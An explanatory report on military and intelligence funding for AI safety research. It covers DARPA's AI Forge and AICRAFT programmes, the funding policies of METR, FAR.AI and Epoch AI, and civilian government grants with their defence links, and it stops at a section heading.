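# Would AI safety nonprofits and frontier labs accept military or intelligence research funding?

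## What military and intelligence money is on offer for AI safety research?

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers never intended. Much of the work is technical, such as trying to understand what goes on inside a model, testing what it can do, and building checks that hold even when it misbehaves. Armed forces want a good deal of the same work done because officers can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict, and an enemy will try to trick it. In June 2026 the US military's research agency began recruiting universities for a programme on these problems.

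Outside universities, safety nonprofits and frontier labs do most AI safety research. Safety nonprofits are charities or similar bodies that mainly do research, testing or advocacy to reduce risks from advanced AI. They include Redwood Research and METR, both in California, and philanthropists have paid for most of their work. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. They have their own safety teams and far more money than the nonprofits.

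The government funder mentioned most often is DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It is part of the US Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) and pays outside teams to do high-risk research. It gave early funding to stealth aircraft and the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. AI is now a large part of what it funds. In *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, an overview of its AI work, DARPA said it had spent more than $2 billion on one AI campaign since 2018 and estimated that roughly 70% of its current programmes benefit from AI. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, does a similar job for the US intelligence agencies.

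### Four arrangements that people confuse

"Taking military money" can mean several quite different things, and one of the arrangements that people file under it involves no payment at all.

A **research grant or contract** pays a team to find something out. With a grant, the agency funds the work but has little involvement in it. A cooperative agreement is similar, but agency staff take a substantial part in the project. With a procurement contract, the agency buys the research as a service, with set deliverables, under the government's ordinary purchasing rules. All three usually produce papers, code and reports.

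A **prototype agreement** pays for a working version of something the military can try out. It is normally an "other transaction agreement", a contract outside the ordinary procurement rules that lets the two sides negotiate terms such as who owns the results. Congress created these agreements partly to attract companies that would not accept standard defence contracting, and nonprofit research institutions can take part too. If the Pentagon chose the team by competition and the prototype works, it can award the team a production contract without a new competition. The best-known examples in AI are the deals that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced in July 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, not necessarily what a lab has received.

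The **sale of a product** makes the military a customer and need not involve any research. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight US companies signed agreements in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use". The eight were SpaceX (the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on how the military could use its models.

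**Unpaid testing** is a separate category because a lab that lets the government test a model before release is cooperating with it without selling it anything. The main US agency for this testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When the Commerce Department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute, its tasks included signing voluntary agreements with private AI developers and evaluators, according to SSTI, a group that follows innovation policy.

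CAISI has since changed its name again, to CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change follows a wider federal switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) described in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Most documents about the programme described below use the older name. The agency's place in government may also be changing. In October 2026 The Information reported a plan to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the heads of science policy and cyber policy, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Testing would still be unpaid, but it would be closer to the people who run national security policy.

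A single call for proposals can lead to more than one of these arrangements. DARPA's June 2026 call, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), listed four possible forms of award: a procurement contract, a cooperative agreement, and two kinds of other transaction agreement, one for research and one for prototypes. Two teams could therefore answer the same call and take on quite different obligations. Anyone who wants to know what an organisation has agreed to needs the agreement itself, or at least its type, and not just the name of the programme.

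### How the Pentagon sorts its research

The Pentagon also divides its research budget by how close the work is to use. Three categories make up what it calls science and technology:

- **6.1, basic research**, is work without a specific application in mind.
- **6.2, applied research**, looks for ways to meet a known military need.
- **6.3, advanced technology development**, builds and tests components or demonstrators, often in realistic conditions.

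Higher numbers cover later prototypes, full development of weapons and other systems, and upgrades to equipment already in service. The numbering comes from the budget codes. DARPA's main basic research line, for example, has the code 0601101E, in which "06" means research and development, "01" means basic research, and "E" means DARPA. *Defense Research Sciences*, a summary of that line by the federal spending tracker HigherGov, describes its aim as discovering new scientific phenomena and exploring their potential for defence. Even the most academic part of the Pentagon's research budget is therefore funded with possible defence uses in mind.

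Basic research is a small part of the Pentagon's research budget. For fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon requested roughly $143 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation, of which about $2.5 billion, or under 2%, was for basic research. All three science and technology categories, including basic research, made up about 12% of the request, and the rest was for later stages. The Pentagon sends Congress a list of every research line each year, most recently the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

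"Fundamental research", a term in many university contracts, means research whose results the researchers expect to publish and share openly. It is not the same as basic research. Under Pentagon policy, it includes 6.1 work done anywhere and 6.2 work done on a university campus. An applied project with a military purpose can therefore count as fundamental research, which is one reason critics distrust such labels.

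### AI Forge

The largest open invitation to safety researchers at the moment is AI Forge. It began as one line in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for a technology programme led by DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF, a large civilian funder of university science) as partners. The three subjects it listed for the programme became AI Forge's research areas: AI interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), AI control (keeping a model within set bounds) and adversarial robustness (making a model work reliably under attack).

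In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. On 1 June it published the programme's founding report, *AI Forge*. *AI Forge* lists fifteen research challenges that came from the workshop and from conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan.

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that commercial developers neglect these problems because solving them brings no quick profit. That claim is too strong for the field as a whole, since the frontier labs spend their own money on interpretability and control. It is more convincing for needs specific to the customer, such as formal certification or agents that move between networks with different levels of secrecy. Besides making AI more reliable, DARPA openly aims to get it into use sooner. In its announcement of the programme,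 *AI Forge* (2026), it hypothesises that early, shared research in these areas can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies.

AI Forge is not a civilian programme, even though NSF helps run it. NSF's page, *AI Forge*, repeats DARPA's account almost line for line, including the goal of breakthroughs "for national security". Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, described its structure in an August 2026 talk, *Frontier AI for National Security*. A governing council, with DARPA as lead and NSF as co-lead, approves the projects. There are also two advisory boards, a scientific one for the frontier companies and another for national security. Universities do the research, using model credits and computing power that few could afford alone.

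Riverside Research, a nonprofit that works mainly for defence and intelligence agencies, manages the programme day to day. The software company GovSignals runs the programme's website and explains the procedure there, in *About AI Forge*. A university joins the forum, waits for a call, and submits a five-page abstract on one challenge, with a limit of one abstract per cycle. The council picks some teams to pitch in person or by video, then chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. After twelve months, the teams demonstrate their results to the council. A winning university therefore signs with a nonprofit, but the government provides the money and chooses the projects.

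Intelligence funding is harder to trace. GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors, including IARPA, US Cyber Command and the special operations command, but gives no funding amounts for any of them.

In its June call to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA offered $750,000 to $3 million or more per project for up to a year, and expected to make several awards a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but excluding hardware and cloud computing. DARPA has published no total for the programme. Ten projects at $3 million each would cost $30 million a year, which is a lot for academic interpretability research but very little by Pentagon standards. A project at the first-round cap would be less than 1% of the ceiling on one lab's 2025 agreement.

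Some of DARPA's conditions are common in open science. It wants participants to share what they produce, preferably under permissive open-source licences, and told universities that could not accept this not to reply. Other conditions are more typical of defence work. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch stage, and each university must meet a basic federal standard for protecting contract information. DARPA calls the work "fundamental" both in its call and on the forum's site, but does not say in either place which budget category pays for it.

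### Which companies, and which winners?

DARPA has not named the eight companies. Its report and call give only the number, and Marge also gave only the number in August. Nothing but the number connects them to the eight companies that signed the classified-network deals in May, and the workshop took place before those deals. It is therefore not public whether Anthropic attended, or whether it stayed involved after its quarrel with the Pentagon.

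It's unclear whether any company has formally joined. In the June call, DARPA warned universities that it might show their replies to company representatives "upon their future participation in the forum", so companies had apparently not joined by then. In August, GovSignals' list of participants included government sponsors and universities but no companies. DARPA was still trying to recruit them. On the programme's main page, *AI Forge*, it offers frontier companies "national security credibility", access to university talent, and influence over how the government will verify future AI systems.

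No awards have been made public either. DARPA received nearly 130 replies to its June call, and in August the forum's site listed 129 participating institutions and zero active projects. GovSignals later marked the first cycle as closed in *AI Forge Research Forum*. By November the forum's site had posted challenges for a second cycle under the heading *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, with AI assurance as a fourth research area. It still didn't list any winners. Riverside may well have chosen teams and be negotiating subcontracts with them. For now, AI Forge is better evidence of what research the US government wants to fund than of who would accept the money.

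### Where a nonprofit would fit

Only US universities and the military academies can lead a project under DARPA's call. National laboratories and government-sponsored research centres can't take part. Universities may bring in subcontractors, consultants and industry partners if Riverside approves. The published answers to applicants' questions don't mention charities, but a safety nonprofit would probably join as a junior partner on a university's bid. Its share would come out of the university's budget, which is capped at $1.5 million, and might be a few hundred thousand dollars for a year's work. The nonprofit would be a subcontractor to the university, which would be a subcontractor to Riverside, leaving two organisations between the nonprofit and DARPA.

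A nonprofit that wanted to lead its own project would have to apply elsewhere. DARPA usually opens its ordinary calls to any organisation capable of doing the work, and it has also paid for alignment research through a separate scheme, AICRAFT. But ordinary calls have short deadlines. For the decentralised AI project, DARPA allowed less than three weeks between posting the call and the deadline for abstracts, and about eleven weeks for full proposals. A university with a contracts office can meet those deadlines, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff and no history of government work might join another organisation's bid just to avoid the paperwork.

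## Which AI safety organisations have taken military money, and which rule it out?

AICRAFT was a small exploratory DARPA project, which the agency calls a "seedling", for alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend. AE Studio, a software company with its own alignment research team, ran the project, which was open to applications in March 2026.

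The project mainly tested a way of managing research. AE Studio suspected that alignment researchers think of more experiments than they have time to run, and it pointed out that the United States has far more machine learning engineers than alignment specialists. It proposed to lend engineers to six researchers for a two-week sprint each. The researcher would spend about two hours a week planning and reviewing, while AE Studio's staff put in 60 hours or more of building and testing. AE Studio would also provide cloud computing and access to frontier models. Each researcher would receive a report of the results and a $1,000 stipend, or about $250 an hour. AE Studio would recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension.

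AE Studio asked applicants for a 500-word abstract and estimated that the whole form would take less than ten minutes. It judged the proposals itself and wanted risky ideas that a researcher's employer or the usual funders wouldn't back. A defender of the project classed it as category 6.1, basic research, although AE Studio had pitched it partly by citing the military's need for AI that behaves predictably.

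People with jobs at universities or companies could take part if they were able to sign a subcontract with AE Studio, so they would not be contracting directly with DARPA. Someone who works at a nonprofit could therefore have joined AICRAFT as an outside consultant without the nonprofit receiving any money, and a rule about the nonprofit's own income wouldn't cover that.

The six stipends for researchers total only $6,000, so most of what DARPA paid presumably went on AE Studio's engineers and computing. The engineering time and any rights to the results were more valuable to a researcher than the stipend. One reader of the call asked who would own the code and data, and what requirements a researcher would have to meet before publishing. It makes sense to settle these questions before signing, because a new training method is not much use to other researchers if they can see only a summary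 report.

Neither the names of the six researchers nor the results of their sprints appear to be public. Applications closed on 27 March and AE Studio promised decisions in April, so the pilots should have finished months ago. It is also unclear whether DARPA extended any of them.

AE Studio is using the format again, which is one indirect sign that somebody in government liked it. Mike Vaiana of AE Studio has announced, apparently after June 2026, a "new government-funded research program", with six researchers and two-week sprints as before. His summary doesn't identify the funder. DARPA is the obvious guess, but it could be someone else, since a charity that AE Studio founded has money from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Applicants to the new programme must try to answer one of six questions that AE Studio has set, whereas AICRAFT invited any testable idea in control,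 alignment or interpretability.

### Was AICRAFT the first of its kind?

AE Studio called AICRAFT the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment research community, though at one point it added that this was only to its knowledge. The claim is true in a narrow sense at best.

DARPA had funded closely related work at least two years earlier. At a defence industry symposium on 31 October 2023, DARPA programme manager Alvaro Velasquez discussed work he had funded on the weaknesses of large language models. He said the models were "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend", according to *DARPA has had a profound interest in artificial intelligence* (2023), a blog's copy of a Washington Times report. Finding those weaknesses is part of adversarial robustness, which is now one of AI Forge's research areas and is also studied by safety nonprofits such as FAR.AI.

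Some university researchers who work on interpretability also have defence and intelligence funding. One is Xiang Ren of the University of Southern California, a co-author of *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026). The paper's acknowledgements list an IARPA contract, a DARPA award and a National Science Foundation grant among the sources of support for his research. The reference numbers suggest that the IARPA and DARPA funding began in 2022. The acknowledgement covers Ren's research in general, so neither agency necessarily paid for this paper or had alignment in mind when it made its award.

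DARPA also held a workshop with frontier AI companies, which employ many alignment researchers, two months before the AICRAFT call. The word "direct" overstates the connection, because AICRAFT's participants signed with AE Studio rather than DARPA.

AICRAFT may still have been the first DARPA project to recruit self-described alignment researchers on their own online forum, where at least one reader objected to any military recruiting. Recruiting there first would not make AICRAFT the first Pentagon-funded research useful to AI safety.

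### AE Studio and the charity it founded

AE Studio openly wants more of this work. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, it relayed DARPA's call to universities and welcomed the programme as a way to get alignment research "deployed into government and military applications". Its web page *We do alignment work on neglected approaches* describes the company as "ready to contract" and displays badges from three government marketplaces, one each for DARPA, IARPA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

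Each badge marks AE Studio's work as "awardable", which means assessors have judged it suitable for an agency to buy, but no agency has to buy it. AE Studio displays no contract beside the badges. The badges are good evidence that the company wants to sell to the military and intelligence agencies, and AICRAFT is the evidence that DARPA has paid it.

The work behind the Pentagon badge is a technique called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). AE Studio developed it in collaboration with Anthropic, which published an account titled *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. During training, GRAM steers risky knowledge into separate modules of the model, which the developer can later switch off. Knowledge of virology, for example, can help a scientist make a vaccine or a criminal make a weapon. The researchers wanted to restrict such knowledge precisely while leaving it available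 to users the developer trusts.

A defence agency would have reason to be interested, since it might expect to be one of the trusted users. But the collaboration doesn't show that Anthropic received Pentagon money for GRAM or had any part in listing the technique on the marketplace. AE Studio also counts researchers from Redwood Research and Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US nuclear weapons lab, as collaborators. Working together on a paper doesn't mean sharing funders, so this isn't evidence about Redwood's funding either.

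The charity is the AI Alignment Foundation. Its portfolio overlaps with AE Studio's and includes gradient routing, the family of methods that GRAM belongs to. *Current openings*, the foundation's short introduction for job applicants, names UK AISI, the Amaranth Foundation and Anthropic among the funders of its work, and says it engages actively "with DARPA and other US government research programs". That could mean anything from attending meetings to holding a contract. The foundation is plainly willing to deal with DARPA, but it doesn't list DARPA as a funder and hasn't said that it has taken DARPA's money.

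### METR's rule on AI company money

AE Studio is a company that looks for government customers. The funding rules that safety nonprofits publish concern money from AI companies, not from governments.

METR has the strictest published position on funding of the three nonprofits compared here. It studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, and it reviews some of the companies' risk reports. METR states on its "About" page that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", which describes its record but doesn't promise anything about the future. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, which it needs for its tests, and it discloses this in the same sentence.

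METR has an explicit rule that it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", which it repeats in *Why donate*. The words "at the direction of" presumably also cover gifts that an employee makes through a charitable fund. The rule mentions only employees, so on its face former employees could still give.

METR now takes nothing from staff at the companies it assesses, but its policy used to be looser. In an earlier appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who fund this field, METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. It listed this, along with the free model access, as an example of the conflicting incentives it faced. METR said only that it had not accepted payment from the frontier labs themselves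 for running evaluations.

METR doesn't mention military or intelligence money on its "About" page or its donation page. It takes money from governments, including a grant from UK AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office, so it has no general objection to public funders. It names no defence or intelligence agency among its supporters, but the list is incomplete because METR also thanks "many others".

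### FAR.AI and Epoch AI

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that works on making AI systems robust and trustworthy, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total revenue in a year, according to the consulting policy in its *We are committed to transparency*. The cap also covers charities acting on a developer's behalf. FAR.AI normally charges companies market rates to avoid subsidising them, and its leadership must approve every engagement.

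It is less clear how the cap applies to grants. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the organisation's principal supporters for 2025. Most were philanthropic funders, but one was the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier labs' industry body. Under a strict reading of the cap, that might count as money from a charity acting for developers, though under a looser one it would count as a grant from an independent fund. None of the principal supporters was a defence or intelligence agency.

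FAR.AI lists "governments and standards bodies" among the clients it will work with, and may advise them for free, but it doesn't say whether these include defence ministries. Its publishing rules would probably matter more in practice. FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that don't disclose confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It will sign non-disclosure agreements and hand over ownership of contract work, but it won't sign anything that would stop it commenting freely on publicly available models. An open project on AI Forge's terms looks compatible with these rules, but a classified contract would be much harder to reconcile with them.

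Epoch AI is the most relaxed of the three about company money. It is only arguably a safety nonprofit, since it studies where AI is heading and takes no position on whether faster progress is good. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid and unpaid work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, among others. Rather than cap company money, Epoch relies on disclosure and editorial control. Before taking on a partner it asks, among other things, whether the work will be public, whether Epoch will have full editorial independence over what it publishes, and whether the partner's decisions will affect the course of AI.

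The Pentagon would do fairly well on that last test, and Epoch says it particularly likes partners in government. Its government clients so far include the EU AI Office, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a civilian British funder modelled on DARPA. Epoch also accepts that some work for governments on sensitive topics will stay unpublished, though it calls these cases exceptions. Epoch doesn't mention military money, but a defence agency could satisfy its published rules more easily than those of the other two organisations.

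| Organisation | What it says about AI company money | What it says about military or intelligence money | Such money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio (a company) | Names Anthropic researchers as collaborators; states no limit | Seeks it openly | Yes, from DARPA for AICRAFT |
| AI Alignment Foundation | Accepts it; names Anthropic as a funder | Engages with DARPA; no stated rule on funding | None named |
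| METR | Has not accepted any; bars gifts from frontier company employees; uses free model access | Silent | None named; list of supporters is partial |
| FAR.AI | Caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10% a year | Silent; accepts governments as clients | None among its principal supporters for 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Accepts it, with disclosure and editorial independence | Silent; accepts governments as clients | None listed; small sums may not appear |

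"Silent" refers to the funding pages described above. The field also includes Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research and others, which aren't bound by METR's choices about funders.

### How to read the silence

None of the three nonprofits rules out or invites military money on these pages, but that doesn't mean they would accept it. FAR.AI and Epoch both refer to working with governments, which could cover a defence ministry. However, the government clients Epoch lists are civilian, and such general wording is weak evidence that anyone at either organisation has considered working with the Pentagon.

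The silence doesn't show that METR would refuse military money either. Its rule against gifts from company employees addresses a specific conflict of interest. METR assesses the companies' models and safety claims, and its findings would carry less weight if the companies' staff were paying for them. It doesn't assess the Pentagon in that way, so the rule needn't reflect a general wariness of powerful funders. Someone at METR could consistently refuse OpenAI's money and accept DARPA's, or object to both for different reasons.

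The simplest explanation is that few safety nonprofits have had to decide whether to take military money. AI Forge's call is only months old, and nonprofits can't lead projects under it. The sums a nonprofit could get are also small compared with what philanthropists now give. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates* in August 2026. A whole AI Forge project at the first-round cap would be about 2% of that. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and Epoch received a single $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Organisations with this much funding can do without DARPA's money whether or not they object to it, so its absence from their accounts is weak evidence of their principles.

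Small payments could also go unreported. Epoch lists only donations of $70,000 or more, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. An AICRAFT stipend would fall far below both thresholds, and it would normally go to the researcher rather than the organisation.

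## Why do nonprofits take civilian government grants, and how separate are they from defence?

METR, FAR.AI and Epoch AI have worked for civilian government bodies, but none of them lists a defence agency as a funder. Some of those civilian bodies work closely with armed forces and intelligence agencies. A nonprofit that takes their money but would refuse DARPA's needs to explain how the two differ.

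### What the civilian money pays for

In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million to nonprofits, universities and companies. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications and awarded grants to 60 projects. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and it trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals.

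Some of this money came from companies. By the time UK AISI announced the grants, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were also backers. Each backer can issue its own grant agreement with its own terms, so a nonprofit that refuses company money would have to ask which backer was paying for its grant, even though a government institute runs the fund.

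The fund may also have been a one-off. UK AISI planned to open a second round in the summer, but now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

UK AISI buys work as well as funding it. In October 2025 its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), agreed to pay the French nonprofit SaferAI £63,542.92 to review UK AISI's methods for assessing risk. The notice on the government's procurement site, Find Tender's *Justification* (2025), records a single bidder and no open competition. According to Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, the UK arm of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, is the supplier for a £5 million contract to research and test what AI models can do in cyberattacks and when they act on their own. The contract is worth several times the first-round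 cap on an AI Forge project.

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of the most capable models, also pays outside groups for safety work. It offered €9.08 million across six lots, five of them for particular risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. FAR.AI leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Over three years, FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors will study how AI could help someone make such weapons, build tests for that risk, and run them on frontier models.

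The lot was worth about €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post that urged safety groups to bid for such work. An even split would give each of the six organisations about €100,000 a year, enough to fund roughly one researcher.

METR advises the AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control and also has a grant from UK AISI. Epoch AI's government work has mostly been consulting, for DSIT in 2024 and 2025 and for the AI Office in 2026. Epoch also produced a short data analysis of AI chip generations for ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

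In the United States, SecureBio has a contract with CAISI to develop tests of whether AI models could help someone create a biological threat. SecureBio (2026) described the European work as its second major government contract of this kind, after CAISI's.

### The reasons they give

Epoch wants governments to know what AI can do so that they make wiser policy, though it doesn't recommend policies itself. FAR.AI's reason is more about its own survival. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it argued that having several kinds of funder helps it stay independent while working with labs and government agencies, and cope when one source of money ends.

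METR says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and keep its findings accurate. It says this right after explaining that it has not accepted money from AI companies, so it evidently counts a government grant as independent.

UK AISI also offers things a philanthropist usually can't. In *Grants*, which pitches a smaller fund with grants of up to £200,000, UK AISI told researchers that their results might inform its tests of real models and its policy advice. It also seems to be well regarded among safety researchers generally. On UK AISI's website, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, endorsed its alignment work, though that isn't evidence that Redwood has taken its money.

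Most of these reasons would justify taking DARPA's money too. The Pentagon makes important decisions about AI, it would diversify a nonprofit's funding, and it is not an AI company. Unlike the Pentagon, though, the AI Office has legal power over what labs sell. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can test a lab's model and, if it finds a serious risk, require the lab to restrict or withdraw it, so FAR.AI's tests could affect which models reach the public. The Pentagon can pressure a lab only as a large customer, and mostly over the version it will use itself.

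### How the terms compare

Civilian and military funding differ most clearly in purpose. UK AISI set up the Alignment Project to keep advanced AI under control, and the AI Office wants help enforcing a law, while DARPA wants AI that works for national security.

Even civilian grants overlap somewhat with defence. One applicant asked UK AISI whether research could focus on sectors such as national security and defence or health, or should stay general. UK AISI said either was acceptable, according to its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A defence project could therefore have won a grant from the civilian fund, although applicants did not have to propose one.

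Civilian work isn't reliably more open than defence work. The EU tender calls for new testing tools that are "private to the Commission", according to a copy of the notice in AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Secrecy makes sense here because a lab that saw the tests could train its model to pass them, and a detailed account of how AI might help build a weapon is dangerous in itself. UK AISI lets grantees spend money on publishing their results, but it told applicants that it would decide any limits on publication case by case. DARPA wants AI Forge teams to share their work openly, so a nonprofit could end up freer to publish with DARPA's money than with the Commission's. However, AI Forge is among the more open programmes that the Pentagon funds.

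A civilian grant also gives a nonprofit little control over who uses the results. Under the standard grant agreement that DSIT uses for the Alignment Project, the researchers own what they produce, but DSIT gets a permanent, free licence that it can pass on to others. The licence is for "supporting other projects" and extends to use "by any person" anywhere in the world. It has no exception for military projects, so DSIT could pass the work to the Ministry of Defence without asking the researchers. This matters less for published research, which any army can already read, than for code, data and unpublished tools.

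Either side can **cancel** a grant from DSIT, the British ministry, with 30 working days' notice. DSIT can also change the scope of the work or the size of the grant with reasonable notice, but the researchers can't change the work at all. ARIA allows changes if it agrees to them in writing first. The US government can usually cancel its ordinary procurement contracts at will too, so a nonprofit could lose its funding halfway through a project with either kind of funder.

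DSIT's agreement also requires a nonprofit to tell the ministry about any other money it seeks for the same project, and DSIT can forbid it to accept that money. The ministry can also stop a grant and demand its money back if the nonprofit takes funds from anyone whose activities are likely to bring the project or the ministry into disrepute. British officials would be unlikely to put the Pentagon in that category, since the US is a close ally. But a nonprofit that wanted DARPA to fund part of a project supported by an Alignment Project grant would still need DSIT's consent.

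Grantees can't spend the money on lobbying, though they can use it to give evidence to Parliament or advise ministers. UK AISI told applicants that the agreement was typically not negotiable. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, against milestones. A small nonprofit therefore needs enough cash to cover salaries until the payment arrives.

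### The civilian institutes' defence links

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced UK AISI's present name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The institute would concentrate on risks such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or help develop chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

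Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who chaired it, said its focus had been on security "from the start". Both men had reason to play down a change that worried some researchers, but the institute had been testing models for dangerous capabilities well before 2025. If they were right, a nonprofit that took money from the institute when it was still called the AI Safety Institute was already funded by a security body.

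In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the defence partnership as a real shift in the government's attention towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. She welcomed the prospect of scrutiny but warned that superficial checks could lead to unsafe systems being declared safe. The government announced a narrower partnership, to assess the risks that frontier AI poses, with no plan for UK AISI to help the armed forces use the technology. Khlaaf's worry is still reasonable, because a body that tests a system for the armed forces may come under pressure to pass it.

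The American links are closer. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, set up a taskforce on AI and national security called TRAINS, which it still chairs. The founding members included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members agreed to develop tests and assess risks together, on subjects including "conventional military capabilities", biological weapons and cyberattacks. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The Biden administration created TRAINS when the institute still had "safety" in its name, so the current government's preference for the word "security" doesn't explain the taskforce.

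CAISI's 2026 agreements with AI developers allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part, according to NIST (2026). Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A military or intelligence evaluator could therefore work on such a model through a civilian agency.

AI Forge ties civilian agencies to defence more closely, since the National Science Foundation and CAISI work with DARPA on this defence programme. In DARPA's announcement, Erwin Gianchandani of the National Science Foundation spoke of connecting university research with "the use cases surfaced by the intelligence community". This doesn't turn ordinary National Science Foundation grants into military money, but researchers can no longer assume a programme is civilian just because the foundation's name is on it.

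### Is it inconsistent to take one and refuse the other?

Given these links, critics could argue that a nonprofit that takes UK AISI's money but would refuse DARPA's has already accepted security money, and so objects only to DARPA's name. UK AISI works with defence scientists and an intelligence agency, its leaders describe its job as security, and its parent ministry can pass on what its grantees produce.

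The usual reply is that the two differ in purpose and control. UK AISI may share staff time and findings with the Ministry of Defence, but a science ministry decides what to fund, and it wants to know whether AI is dangerous. DARPA reports to the Pentagon, which wants AI that soldiers and analysts can use. On this view, a nonprofit can accept a grant from UK AISI and still refuse one from DARPA.

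How well this reply works depends on what the nonprofit objects to. If it wants nothing to do with the military, or doesn't want the military to benefit from its research, DSIT's licence alone is enough to make the reply fail. The reply is much stronger if the nonprofit objects to letting a military choose its research questions. Defence and intelligence officials helped DARPA set AI Forge's challenges, whereas LawZero proposed its own project to UK AISI, whose experts then helped applicants refine their plans. DSIT could use its power over a grant's scope to push the work toward defence, but having that power isn't evidence that it has done so.

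The charge of inconsistency also doesn't show that anyone should take DARPA's money, because a nonprofit persuaded by it could just as well stop taking money from UK AISI.

Some civilian funders are closer to defence than others. The AI Office is the furthest away, because the AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. CAISI is much closer. SecureBio's tests for CAISI cover a subject TRAINS also works on, so Pentagon officials may well see the results. But SecureBio is also supplying biological tests to the AI Office, and both customers want to know whether a model makes it easier to create a dangerous virus. It would be odd to call that military research just because some Pentagon officials read the results.

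Some of AI Forge's challenges are harder to defend in this way. Agents that move between networks with different levels of secrecy would have few users outside defence and intelligence, so a nonprofit working on them could hardly claim a civilian purpose.

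## What have frontier labs agreed to do for the military since 2024?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's rules banned military use of its models. By May 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, where Anthropic's Claude models had become available eighteen months earlier. Safety nonprofits have mostly worked for civilian bodies, but the labs sell directly to the armed forces, and very little of the work they have publicly promised is safety research.

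### How the bans went

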